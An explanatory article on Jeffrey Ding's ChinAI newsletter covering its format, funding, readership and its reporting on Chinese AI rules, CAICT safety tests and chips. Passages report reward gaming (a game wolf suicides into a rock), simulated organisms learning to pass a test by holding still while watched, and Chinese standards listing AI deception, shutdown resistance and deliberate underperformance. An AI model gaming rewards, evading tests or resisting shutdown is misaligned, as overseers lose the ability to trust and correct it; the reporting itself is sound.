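# The ChinAI Newsletter since 2020: Jeffrey Ding's translations of Chinese writing on AI

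## How ChinAI is written, funded and read

ChinAI is a free email newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese-language writing about artificial intelligence into English and comments on it. He started it in 2018 and had reached issue #372 by 24 August 2026. Most issues centre on one Chinese article or report, called the "feature translation". Ding summarises it in the email and usually links to a full English translation. The articles come from technology news sites, magazines, government-linked research institutes and individual commentators, and cover subjects such as chip clusters, safety tests and the working lives of programmers.

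In *ChinAI Newsletter*, the notes to the newsletter's audio edition, Ding describes the project as a bet that, on many questions about Chinese AI, the people who know the most are Chinese people already publishing in Chinese. He grants that journalists and China specialists offer things a translator does not, such as reporting on the ground. The case for translating rests on an imbalance, which is the first lesson in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (Ding, 2019). When DeepMind or OpenAI announces a breakthrough, Chinese outlets translate and analyse the news within a day or two, because China's science and technology media are highly competitive and growing fast. English readers had no similar service for news about Chinese AI.

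Ding began the newsletter at Oxford, where he was a Rhodes Scholar and a doctoral candidate in international relations. He also held research posts at the university's Future of Humanity Institute and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. His CV then lists a predoctoral fellowship from 2020 to 2021 and a postdoctoral fellowship from 2021 to 2022 at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence sponsored the postdoctoral fellowship, according to his CISAC biography, *Jeffrey Ding*. In 2022 he became an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University.

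Ding's changes of employer had surprisingly little effect on ChinAI. The line about his employer at the foot of each email changed, but the description above it, "(sometimes) weekly translations", stayed the same, as did the appeal for money and the basic layout. He hosted three podcast interviews in late 2019, subscriptions passed 10,000 while he was at Stanford, and machine-read audio editions began in August 2023, when he was at George Washington, but it's hard to see how his employer contributed to any of these. He also kept up a near-weekly pace in his faculty job, putting out 140 issues in the 159 weeks between issue #232, on 7 August 2023, and issue #372.

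### One issue, from source to reader

Issue #184, from 2022, illustrates the format. Its feature translation comes from Caijing ELaw, a public account on the messaging app WeChat that Ding called one of his favourites in the issue. The account covers internet governance and has ties to *Caijing*, a business magazine with a reputation for critical investigations. The article is about what it is like to be 35 years old at a big Chinese technology company. Ding's summary doesn't mention artificial intelligence, which suggests that he interprets the newsletter's remit loosely.

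The email opens with a greeting, a request for subscriptions and a link to the archive. A paragraph headed "Context" then explains where the article comes from and why it appeared. Yang Xi, a 38-year-old programmer, had gone viral with a video about his negotiated resignation from a large internet company. This paragraph may be the most useful part of the issue for readers who have never heard of Caijing ELaw, because it gives them some idea of how far to trust what follows.

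The "Key Takeaways" come next, where Ding paraphrases and quotes the article. Colleagues joke that programmers nearing 40 should report to Didi as drivers or to Meituan as couriers. Ran Tao, a former head of global recruitment at Huawei, describes how few promotions lead from the middle ranks to the top. Xia Bingqing, a professor at East China Normal University who did fieldwork in the industry, found that the work had become standardised and repetitive, like assembly-line work. Several people in the article live partly on side businesses. Yang has driven for Didi on his commute since 2017, and Liu Meng, whose employer laid her off in April 2022 when she was exactly 35, sells products for mothers and infants.

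The article's only statistics come from Maimai, a Chinese careers platform. Of the over-35s who leave large technology firms, more than 40% choose promising small and medium-sized companies and 38.2% start their own businesses. These figures reach the reader third-hand, through Caijing ELaw and then Ding, who gives no sample size. The rest of the evidence is a handful of personal histories and Xia's fieldwork. Together, this is enough to show that the "35-year-old crisis" is a live topic in China, but not to measure it.

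A one-line link to the full translation follows. Readers need it because the takeaways don't always make clear who is speaking. One takeaway traces the Chinese nickname for a big tech company, which also means "big factory", to the repetitiveness of the work. That could be Xia's claim, the reporters' claim or Ding's own explanation, and readers can only tell from the full text.

The fourth-anniversary issue closes with "Four to Forward", a list of recommended links that usually point to other people's research and journalism. This time Ding listed his favourite ChinAI issues of the past year, on humorous memes about AI failures, a badly specified AI system that went viral, an online group devoted to resisting dependence on technology, and a white paper on China's computing power.

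### Around the Horn, contributors and audio

About every eighth issue, Ding replaces the feature translation with "Around the Horn", a format named after an ESPN sports talk show. He previews ten Chinese articles from roughly the past week, each with a short summary, a note on the outlet and a link to the original. Readers vote by email or in the comments on which article he should translate next. In *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, from late summer 2025, he wrote that these issues reflect the purpose of the whole newsletter: "read the stuff that smart Chinese people are reading and writing".

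They also give the best available view of what he reads. That episode and ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from summer 2026, together list twenty articles from sixteen outlets. Only two outlets appear in both episodes, the technology news site Leiphone and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT supplied three of the twenty articles, and most of the rest came from technology and business media. The subjects vary widely and include a bug that made a DeepSeek model insert a stray Chinese character into its output, the return rates of companion robots, and an ice factory at work during a heatwave.

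The vote is informal. One reader of the 2026 episode ranked a Duke professor's lecture third and admitted bias, having taken a course with him.

Ding also writes anniversary reviews, which are the closest thing in ChinAI to cumulative findings. The first was the 2019 lessons on the language imbalance. The seventh-year review appeared on 17 March 2025, and the eighth, from April 2026, lists eight things he had learned about China's AI ecosystem over the year. He also occasionally returns to an old subject, as in a March 2026 issue on "China's Palantir" that updated one from May 2018.

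Ding turned to outside contributors partly because severe neck pain had forced him to stop producing 10,000-word translations every week, as he explained in ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). For that issue, an anonymous contributor attended the conference, took notes and translated speeches and slides. The issue separates the contributor's views from Ding's more clearly than most do. The contributor doubts that a Shenzhen laboratory's home-grown code-hosting site will reduce China's dependence on American platforms, and Ding, under a separate heading, wonders whether the Beijing Academy adds anything to leading technical research beyond what companies such as Megvii were already doing.

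The audio editions are machine narrations by a company called TYPE III AUDIO, and most run about six to eleven minutes. They include the email but not the translation it discusses. In March 2026 Ding featured a Chinese treatise of 10,000 characters, and the narration of that issue lasts under six minutes. In the 2019 podcasts, by contrast, Ding interviewed each guest about one text, which he promised to have read in full, including the footnotes, and set aside a segment for disputing specific claims in it.

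### Money and readers

Ding funds ChinAI by what he calls a "*Guardian*/Wikipedia-style tipping model". Readers can pay for a subscription, but everyone receives the same content, so a payment works as a donation. In 2019 Ding wrote that a good chunk of the fees went to contributors for their translations and analysis, and in the August 2026 issue he still listed paying them as a purpose of his appeal. He publishes no accounts, so the sums are unknown.

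Subscribers who pay get no extra reading, but they have had small privileges. In 2019 they received a document that sorted all the translations by category. In Around the Horn their votes count for slightly more, which gives them a little more say in what everyone reads.

The audience has grown steadily but remains small. Ding had more than 4,000 subscribers in 2019, and over 100 people were paying by that November. In 2022 he reported 10,000 subscribers, of whom more than 180, or under 2%, were paying. The total was above 12,000 by February 2023, and George Washington University's staff page, *Jeffrey Ding*, gives the same number. An undated ChinaFile biography, presumably later, gives a total of more than 14,000. The only source for 2026 is Reletter's directory entry, *ChinAI Newsletter*, which lists "hundreds of paid subscribers" and no total. Such directories are weak evidence, but the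 entry is consistent with the earlier counts.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast that covers some of the same ground as ChinAI, has a host who works on it full time. According to ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review* (2025), it published more than 150 newsletter editions and about a hundred podcast shows that year, and the newsletter grew by 60% to 65,000 subscribers. Ding produces fewer than fifty issues of ChinAI a year alongside a university job.

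Who reads ChinAI may matter more than how many people do, but there is little evidence about who its readers are. According to Ding's ChinaFile biography, subscribers include "leading policymakers, scholars, and journalists", a claim typical of such biographies. In a McKinsey interview shortly before the newsletter's third anniversary, host Michael Chui told Ding that everybody knew him in the "weird corner of the internet" where China and AI meet, and that many others probably should. CSET listed Ding's recommendation of one of its reports as press coverage in CSET's *A Critique of Health Codes as the Digital Leviathan* (2022), but this is weaker evidence of reach because Ding had been a research fellow there.

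ChinAI's small scale is partly deliberate. Ding describes the newsletter as "slow news" and says he picks unglamorous subjects that by design won't attract a crowd. The likes shown on its front page are consistent with that. Of the twelve issues he published between 9 March and early June 2026, the one about the American company Anthropic drew 68 likes, and no other drew more than 28.

### Machine translation and one person's choices

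Growth in paying readers stalled in early 2024. ChinAI issue #258, *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, opens with Ding's remark that paid subscriptions had hit "a bit of a lull". The issue's feature translation was an opinion piece from the *Financial Times*' Chinese edition, in which an English-to-Chinese translator asked whether AI had killed her profession. Ding didn't connect the lull to AI translation.

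Her answer was no, at least not at the top end. She found ChatGPT's raw translations no better than Google Translate's, but valued being able to discuss a phrase with it, as she used to with her sister, a linguist. Her best example of a failure was an English abstract that reported "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak later. In academic English, that means the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. Both tools translated it into Chinese as there being evidence, with some limits, which nearly reversed the meaning. She compared machine translation to McDonald's, which is quick and cheap but has not put good restaurants out of business. Ding declined the comparison with fine dining and likened ChinAI to the soup noodles at a hole-in-the-wall shop that locals swear by.

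This defence of ChinAI is much weaker now than it was. The errors were made by the chatbots of the time when translating into Chinese, whereas Ding translates from Chinese. The *China x AI Reference List August 2025 Update* (2025), a reading list on which Ding gave feedback, still rated machine translation as useful but imperfect. But by October 2026, Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, described his weekly digest of Chinese AI news as mostly the work of an AI agent, which he then fact-checks and edits. That week's edition tracked 132 stories, 68 of them in Chinese. A digest is not a full translation, but someone who only wants to know what a given Chinese article contains now has little need to wait for Ding.

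Software can't as easily replace the judgement that one article out of the week's hundreds deserves an hour, or the knowledge of who published it. If these are now most of what ChinAI offers, Ding's taste, which reflects his opinions, matters more than it did in 2018.

The clearest case of Ding picking a translation to win an argument is *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding 2026), the August 2026 issue on robotics. He opens it by mocking the man who asks about China's robots at his talks whenever he argues that the country has a "diffusion deficit", his term for being worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it. He dedicates the issue to that man. The feature translation, an investigation by the Chinese outlet *LatePost*, holds up well on its own. One of its sources, an investment banker, watched a robot spend fifteen minutes folding a towel and fail to finish. Ding had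 already linked a piece in March warning readers not to be fooled by the robots at the Spring Festival gala, and in April he had run an issue with "overhyped embodied AI" in its title. Someone who followed Chinese writing on robots only through ChinAI would have met the sceptics at least three times in six months, but could not have told how common their view is in the Chinese press.

Ding's selections tilt towards Chinese weakness, but he also includes pieces that point to Chinese strength. In 2026 he translated an article titled "Don't Underestimate DeepSeek" (the first half of the title warns against overestimating Nvidia) and previewed a report that the delivery company Meituan had trained a very large model entirely on Chinese chips.

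Because Ding relies on published writing, he is also limited to what people in China have chosen to publish and were able to publish. He can pass on what *LatePost*'s reporters found out about robot companies' customers, but he will rarely learn of an internal policy dispute that no outlet has covered or whose coverage censors have removed. Contributors' dispatches from events, like the one from Beijing in 2019, only occasionally fill this gap.

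In issue #184, just after celebrating 10,000 subscribers, Ding wrote that "newsletters dominated by a singular (often male) voice" can do harm if they grow too big, and that he wanted more diverse perspectives on Chinese AI. In issue #258, he half-jokingly asked readers to keep reminding him not to let the newsletter get too large, though the same email also asked them to subscribe. Contributors and reader votes bring in other voices, but Ding still edits the contributors' work and draws up the list of ten that readers vote on.

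## What ChinAI shows of Chinese AI regulation and safety work

ChinAI often covers dry documents, but it contains surprisingly little Chinese AI law. Between March 2022 and August 2023, China brought in three national rules on AI, all led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Others translated the legal texts into English. Ding mostly covered related developments, such as how users tried to dodge recommendation algorithms and how a state research institute tested models for safety.

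### Three rules and their translators

The first rule covers the algorithms that decide what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops. CAC circulated a draft in August 2021 and issued the final text with three other government bodies in January 2022, according to Inside Privacy's *China Takes the Lead on Regulating Novel Technologies*. The rule took effect on 1 March 2022. Companies must let users see and remove the keywords in their profiles, which China Briefing's *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1* describes as a first for any algorithm regulation. Platforms that assign work by algorithm must protect workers' pay, hours and rest. The rule also bans algorithms that get users addicted and requires companies to register those most able to sway public opinion.

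Ding seems not to have given this rule an issue of its own. In the ChinAI issue *Resistance in an Algorithmic Society* (September 2021), he linked to commentary on the draft by Helen Toner, Rogier Creemers and Paul Triolo, and to a full translation by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. The Chinese legal debate reached English readers through Interpret, a translation project at the Washington think tank CSIS. Its translations include CAC's account of the legal principles and an article by a competition-law specialist at Nankai University analyzing an infringement case between the video site iQIYI and ByteDance.

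The second rule, on "deep synthesis", took effect on 10 January 2023. China Briefing's *China to Regulate Deep Synthesis (Deepfake) Technology Starting 2023* explains that the term covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes produced with generative models. Companies must label doctored content and get consent before using the technology to edit someone's image or voice, according to IAPP's *New Chinese deep synthesis rules attempt to stamp out deep fakes* (2022). ChinAI appears to have skipped this rule too. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* is an unofficial English text of the rule.

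CAC published a draft of the third rule, on generative AI services, on 11 April 2023, while Chinese companies were rushing to match ChatGPT. DigiChina translated this one too, as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The final version took effect on 15 August. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and take responsibility for what their models generate, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The final text was milder than the draft, which had required accurate output. Companies are instead asked to work on accuracy, and systems that the public can't use are exempt.

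This is the only one of the three that Ding followed closely, and he was more interested in how the rule worked in practice than in its text. In December 2023 he published issue #246, *The State of Large Model Governance in China*. His translation of a Chinese policy institute's report, *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)*, is subtitled "From Rules to Practice". Issue #271 tracked changes to the security standard for generative AI. He later recommended an analysis of the 3,739 generative AI tools in the government's algorithm registry by Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium. In January 2026 he translated a piece on how new rules on AI companions were worrying big technology firms. This follow-up is probably more useful than another English version of the rule would have been, because companies learn what they have to do from the standards and the filing process.

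### Dodging the algorithm

In the September 2021 issue that linked to the draft algorithm rule, Ding translated an article from Truman Story, a nonfiction platform, about a group on the social site Douban whose members were already trying to depend less on technology. The group had started that May and had nearly 16,000 members. Chinese internet users were spending an average of 5.1 hours a day in apps, 24 minutes more than two years earlier.

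The members' complaints closely match the rule. A graduate student called A' Bi founded the group after reading a paper on how algorithms govern food couriers, whose work the labour provisions cover. Xia Xi, who tests self-driving cars in Shanghai, shares a shopping account with her partner and her mother-in-law so that the platform can't work out who she is. The rule would give her a page for deleting her keywords, but she may not trust it, since she rechecks every app's permissions after each phone update. Another member, Stan, uses only the web versions of Weibo and Douban because their slowness stops him scrolling.

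These few people come from a group that attracts discontented people, so the article can't show how common their view was. The group was at least big enough to attract academic attention. Liu (2023) analysed its members' posts in *Discursive Imaginaries and On-the-Ground Practices of Resistance Technologies in Online Communities*.

All of them were trying to get away from companies, but Ding's issues on health codes deal with the state. During the pandemic, a coloured code on a person's phone determined whether they could travel or enter a building. In June 2022 ChinAI covered several hundred bank customers who went to Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, to demand their frozen savings and found their codes had turned red. Issue #203, *A Critique of Health Codes as the Digital Leviathan*, followed that November, weeks before China dropped most of its pandemic controls.

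This worry had already appeared early in the pandemic, when ChinaTalk's *Health QR Codes 2* collected translations of mainland commentators who feared that the "digital Leviathan" would outlive the epidemic. One of them, a researcher at Tencent's internal think tank, argued that Chinese privacy law was inadequate and should move closer to Europe's. That is fairly direct criticism for someone inside a company that helped run the codes. None of the three AI rules would have helped the customers in Zhengzhou, because the rules regulate companies that provide online services, and it was officials who turned the codes red.

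### The wolf and the rock

Ding's best-known example of a safety problem also dates from 2021. In ChinAI #148, *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, he translated an article from the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan about a simple game that had gone viral. An AI-controlled wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 point for running into a rock and lost 0.1 points for every second it took. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the rock and die.

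Suppose a chase lasts 30 seconds. A wolf that fails to catch a sheep loses 3 points, while one that hits the rock straight away loses about 1. If the chance of a catch is *p*, a wolf that chases averages 10*p* − 3 points. This is better than −1 only if *p* is above 0.2, so a wolf that catches a sheep less than one time in five loses fewer points on average by hitting the rock.

Ding presents this as a misspecified system, meaning one whose reward doesn't capture what its designers want. It's a slightly awkward example, because one of the designers, Sdust, said the main problem was too little training, and with more training the wolf did learn to catch sheep. When a reward is badly wrong, more training tends to make the behavior worse, because the system gets better at earning reward for the wrong things. Here the reward seems to have been good enough for a skilled wolf, but an unskilled one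 gave up before it learned to catch sheep.

A better example appears later in the same issue, in a thread of 28 examples from the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating too fast, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and hold still during it. When he made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to behave randomly, so some still passed.

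Most of the Chinese reactions that Ding quotes are about jobs. One person compared the wolves to temporary workers who lose a little of their youth every second, and the sheep to promotions and bonuses they will never get. Running into the rock was *tangping*, or "lying flat", the slang for opting out of overtime and competition. Ding concluded that he could now easily answer people who ask whether anyone in China talks about technical AI safety, by telling them that the discussion has gone viral. That overstates the interest in safety, because the wolf went viral over people's tiredness, although some readers did question the reward design and the Zhihu thread is about safety itself.

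### What CAICT tests

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, is better evidence that Chinese institutions work on AI safety. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* names it as one of the closest Chinese counterparts, in evaluations, to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in late 2023. CAICT works with an industry alliance to recruit companies for its tests, and one of its staff, Wei Kai, is a vice-chair of a safety standards group that first met in March 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

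CAICT published its first safety benchmark in April 2024. It was broad, with categories such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". At the end of that year, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images or other media for resistance to attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. The results it released in May 2025 covered only hallucination. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, from the summer of 2025, Ding compared CAICT's work with two other Chinese safety benchmarks. The SuperCLUE group had last updated its benchmark in January 2024, and Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University had not updated theirs since December 2023. Ding found that only CAICT was still publishing regular updates, but he thought its scope was shrinking.

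He took that back in March 2026. While preparing ChinAI issue #351, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he read a CAICT report from November 2025 and found tests he had missed. In July 2025 CAICT had assessed how safely 15 models write code: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It put one in the "controllable" risk class, three in low, nine in medium and two in high, which are unfavorable results for a state institute to publish about its own country's industry.

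The same report has other findings that are harder to interpret:

- CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new kind of content security risk.
- An unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content 200% more often when testers tried to induce it. That means three times as often, but without the starting rate it could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.
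- Peking University researchers found that the phrase "The distance between two paths in a tree" could send R1 into reasoning that never stopped.

CAICT withholds the company names from most of its scores, so a buyer choosing between Qwen and Zhipu learns only that some models from three companies did badly. CAICT may well need to offer anonymity to get companies to cooperate, but this also removes most of the pressure on them to improve. The coding tests left out ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent.

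For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. The tests Ding highlighted include checks on the safety of AI smartphones and of the platforms on which companies build models, and a measure of how autonomously AI writes code. None of them would show whether a model deceives its developers or could help someone make a biological weapon.

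CAICT also continued to publish quarterly results. Ding listed those for the first quarter of 2026 among the ten articles in issue #358, in May, but his next feature was about DeepSeek. In the second quarter CAICT moved on to agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves. According to ChinAI's two-sentence preview, the agents' content was generally under control apart from some hallucination, but they showed high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas. That sounds like the most important result CAICT has produced, but the preview gives little detail.

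### One word for safety and security

Ding usually writes "safety/security" when he translates CAICT, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both. English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for harm that AI systems cause by accident or by pursuing goals nobody intended, and "security" for attackers, leaks and threats to the state.

Translation can change what a document seems to be about. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed commitments to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can do and set up internal structures to manage the risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, called them "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments" and stressed how closely they resembled the ones companies had made at a summit in Seoul. In issue #344, from January 2026, Ding called them "AI Security and Safety Commitments".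 Both are fair translations of the Chinese name, but Carnegie's sounds like a pledge about catastrophic risk, while Ding's could be mostly about cybersecurity.

Issue #344 was the second of two on a CAICT governance report. The first, ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, shows how much *anquan* covers. People from CAICT, its industry alliance and the ministries for industry and public security wrote the report, which discusses criminal chatbots that anyone can install in five minutes, the 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI content that one news platform blocked in a year, and hallucination rates above 10% in all fifteen models that CAICT tested. It also lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models. Some of its evidence is odd, such as a chess game in which DeepSeek persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed. Ding thinks the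 report wrongly calls the game Chinese chess.

China's programme in that report looks like a large effort on AI safety in the Western sense if *anquan* is always translated as "safety", and like censorship and cyber defence if it is always translated as "security". The 6% figure for DeepSeek's reasoning is an example of this ambiguity, since "sensitive" content in China includes politics. The only way to judge how much Chinese institutions worry about catastrophe is to look at the specific risks they name.

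In his annotations to Xi's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference, *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan points out that "loss of control" can refer to human control of AI, the state's control, or control of an industry. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, one expert thought Xi's wording could reflect greater worry about unpredictable AI, but noted that an essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had taken human control to include preserving human judgement and power.

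### How worried is China?

Official concern about catastrophic risk is now clearer than ChinAI's issues on CAICT suggest. A second Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about such risks even as it promoted AI as an engine of growth. The strongest example is from September 2026, when TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, warned of "recursive self-improvement" that might outrun human control. TC260 also listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models, and covered reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately underperforming on tests. The quotations come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute, wants an international halt to the race for superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs, but the passages it quotes are not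 about data leaks, whether the Chinese term is translated as "safety" or "security".

The mood among researchers seems different. Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), which borrows the name of Ding's newsletter, reported little public worry about AI risk among Chinese researchers in the spring of 2026. This doesn't contradict TC260, because a standards committee can list dangers that few engineers mention in public, and public statements in China are an imperfect guide to what people think.

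Companies' obligations are a better test than either, and on these the sceptics have the stronger case. In an interview that Ding recommended in issue #351, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. Voluntary promises haven't filled the gap. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek was missing when Chinese companies renewed the December 2024 commitments in 2025, and none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul version had fulfilled it. There has been more activity since. In October 2026, AI Safety in China covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from gaming their rewards.

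ChinAI was unlikely to cover all of this, partly because Chinese researchers publish much of their technical safety work in English. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, tested models for frontier risks, which CAICT's recent tests mostly leave out. The lab's technical report was in English, and Ding only included it in his list of links.

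## What ChinAI shows of Chinese chips and large models

The models that CAICT tests need chips, and since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best chips out of China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that on 7 October that year, the Biden administration stopped leading American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The rules also aimed to keep China from making such chips itself. A second package, on 17 October 2023, tightened the controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) describes it as a bet that reluctant companies and allies would eventually comply.

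Washington has since loosened some of the limits, but Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips. In 2025 President Trump announced a 15% levy on Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China. China's government then told leading cloud companies to stop buying Nvidia's H20 while it looked into alleged security threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*. Nvidia restarted production of the stronger H200 in March 2026 after Chinese customers ordered it, but at the end of April Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) still noted a lack of imports. But ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese news, includes a June report that big technology firms were increasingly buying Nvidia's B300, which is still under export controls, directly rather than through middlemen.

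### Renting, faking and listing compute

Ding featured a white paper on China's computing power in issue #159, in autumn 2021, about a year before the first controls.

Ding was less reliable on the export controls themselves. On a podcast about whether AI development should slow down, he said that the October 2022 chip rules applied only to military users. The Center for Humane Technology, which makes the podcast, published a correction, noting that exporters need a licence to sell those chips to any user based in China. The error matters because a military-only rule would have left Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek free to buy the chips, and much of what ChinAI has since translated about chips is about companies that could not buy them.

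The best overview of how the industry coped is ChinAI issue #348, *China's Compute Year in Review*, from February 2026. Ding translated a piece by Yilun Liu that draws together more than ten articles Leiphone published in 2025. Some of it is about fraud in compute leasing, the business of renting out chips. Cloud providers would split a project between them, and one that did 20% of the work would book 100% of the revenue. If five partners each did that on a project worth 100 million yuan, they would report 500 million between them. Zhou Yu, a manager at a financial leasing company, told Leiphone that many listed companies never meant to build a computing business and only wanted to raise their share price by announcing one. Leiphone thought the industry was slowly getting rid of such schemes, but estimates of China's compute based on adding up company announcements may be unreliable for 2025.

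Liu also covered the stock market listings of the "Four Little Dragons" of Chinese graphics chips. Ding's summary names only three: Moore Threads, Muxi and Illuvatar CoreX. The companies were trying to match Nvidia's 4090, not the chips that train frontier models. Ding calls the 4090 an inference chip, meaning one for running finished models, but it is a gaming card from 2022 that many people use for inference, so the companies' target was more modest than his description suggests. The evidence of demand is thin, coming from a project manager at a leasing company who said the firm would "definitely" build projects with domestic chips and was in talks with a supplier.

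Epoch AI describes two versions of Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, which share the same computing die but have different memory. A model processes a prompt in one heavy burst of computing, then generates its answer one token (roughly a word) at a time, fetching its weights from memory for each token. The 950PR, built for processing prompts, can move 1.6 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 4 terabytes for the 950DT, which is due in the last quarter of 2026. If a model fetches 40 gigabytes of weights for every token, a single user could get at most 40 tokens a second from a 950PR and 100 from a 950DT.

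### Why the software matters

A company that replaces its Nvidia chips also loses CUDA, the software that nearly all AI code uses to run on them. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, says engineers who switch have to rewrite code without being sure how well it will run, and lose libraries that others have spent years optimising. Customers are reluctant to move to a platform with few developers, which in turn discourages developers from writing for it. Even Google, Amazon and Meta, which design their own chips, still rely heavily on CUDA and the tools around it. Nvidia's margins on chips are 70% to 80%.

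Huawei's substitute is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). Ding devoted issue #361, in June 2026, to it under the title "What can CANN do for China's independent compute capacity?" In 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek reportedly had to give up training its next reasoning model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips because the chips were unstable, the links between them were slow, and CANN had too many limitations.

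ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* describes several ways Huawei's engineers are working on the problem. They write adapters for PyTorch, the framework most AI researchers already use, so that in principle a researcher can change the chip and leave most of the code alone. They also support a common file format that lets a model trained on other hardware run on Ascend. On 5 August 2025 the company promised to make most of CANN open source. Huawei said it was responding to the many problems customers had raised with Ascend after DeepSeek released its models. For the compiler, which translates a developer's code into instructions for the chip, it promised only open interfaces. Huawei can open its software because it plans to make its money from AI on hardware.

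There are signs that this is working. China AI Dispatch's *Closed in Code*, citing Leiphone, reports that CANN covered under 30% of "operators" in early 2024 and now covers 80% to 90%. Operators are the basic steps of a model, such as multiplying two matrices, and a chipmaker has to supply fast code for them. Moving a model to Ascend used to take months and now takes a week. One training team reached 65% of the chips' theoretical speed, roughly double what it had managed eighteen months earlier. That would be a high figure even on Nvidia hardware, so it is probably a best case.

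Work on CANN can't produce more chips, though, and Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, named chipmaking as a bottleneck alongside weak software. People the Asia Society met at the World AI Conference in July 2026 still wanted more high-end chips, but their labs had reorganised around the shortage. The society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* counts the engineering time spent adapting models to Chinese chips as part of the burden of the controls.

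### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not offer it in China. In *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT*, Matsakis (2023) reported that Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba rushed to announce alternatives as AI share prices soared, soon after the industry began to emerge from a long government clampdown.

Ding's own assessment that year was fairly generous. In *Trends in China's LLMs*, a report for the research group GovAI, he and Jenny Xiao surveyed 26 large Chinese models and concluded that the best were not far behind the West's. They also found Chinese commentators worrying that China was being shut out of generative AI because OpenAI didn't sell access there. One of their two measures of the models was size, which is a poor guide to quality.

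In May 2023 ChinAI began to follow a better guide, the SuperCLUE benchmark, which tested Chinese and foreign models on tasks in Chinese. Its team included many researchers at Westlake University. That month, the best foreign model led the best Chinese model by 30.12%, which casts doubt on the claim that Chinese models were "not far behind", especially in Chinese.

Issue #235, *GPT Medicine Beyond Imagination*, from the summer of 2023, covers the boom in medical models that followed ChatGPT's launch. The Chinese outlet Huxiu had counted at least 18 of them. In one contest, judged by seven experts, a model called MedGPT scored only 0.3 points below doctors from top hospitals. Ding compared this with articles he had run in November 2021, when medical AI from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent was in fashion and all three companies had stumbled. The comparison was useful to English readers, who were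 unlikely to know about the earlier boom.

By April 2024 the SuperCLUE team was comparing 32 models on 2,194 questions. In ChinAI issue #264, *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*, Ding reported that there was still a "significant gap", with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo leading the Chinese models from Baidu and Baichuan by more than four points. He also examined the team's grading method. Four AI models graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the team checked a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found the graders about 94% reliable on average. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the graders, however, so some of its lead may come from grading its own answers.

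ChinAI issue #291, *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones*, from late 2024, reported that the gap between Chinese and foreign models had narrowed to 1.29% in August. It widened to 8% when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On the hardest questions, o1's preview version scored 64.89, while the best Chinese model, from the start-up Zhipu, scored 51.09. Ding made clear in the issue that the headline's claim was true only for prompts in Chinese.

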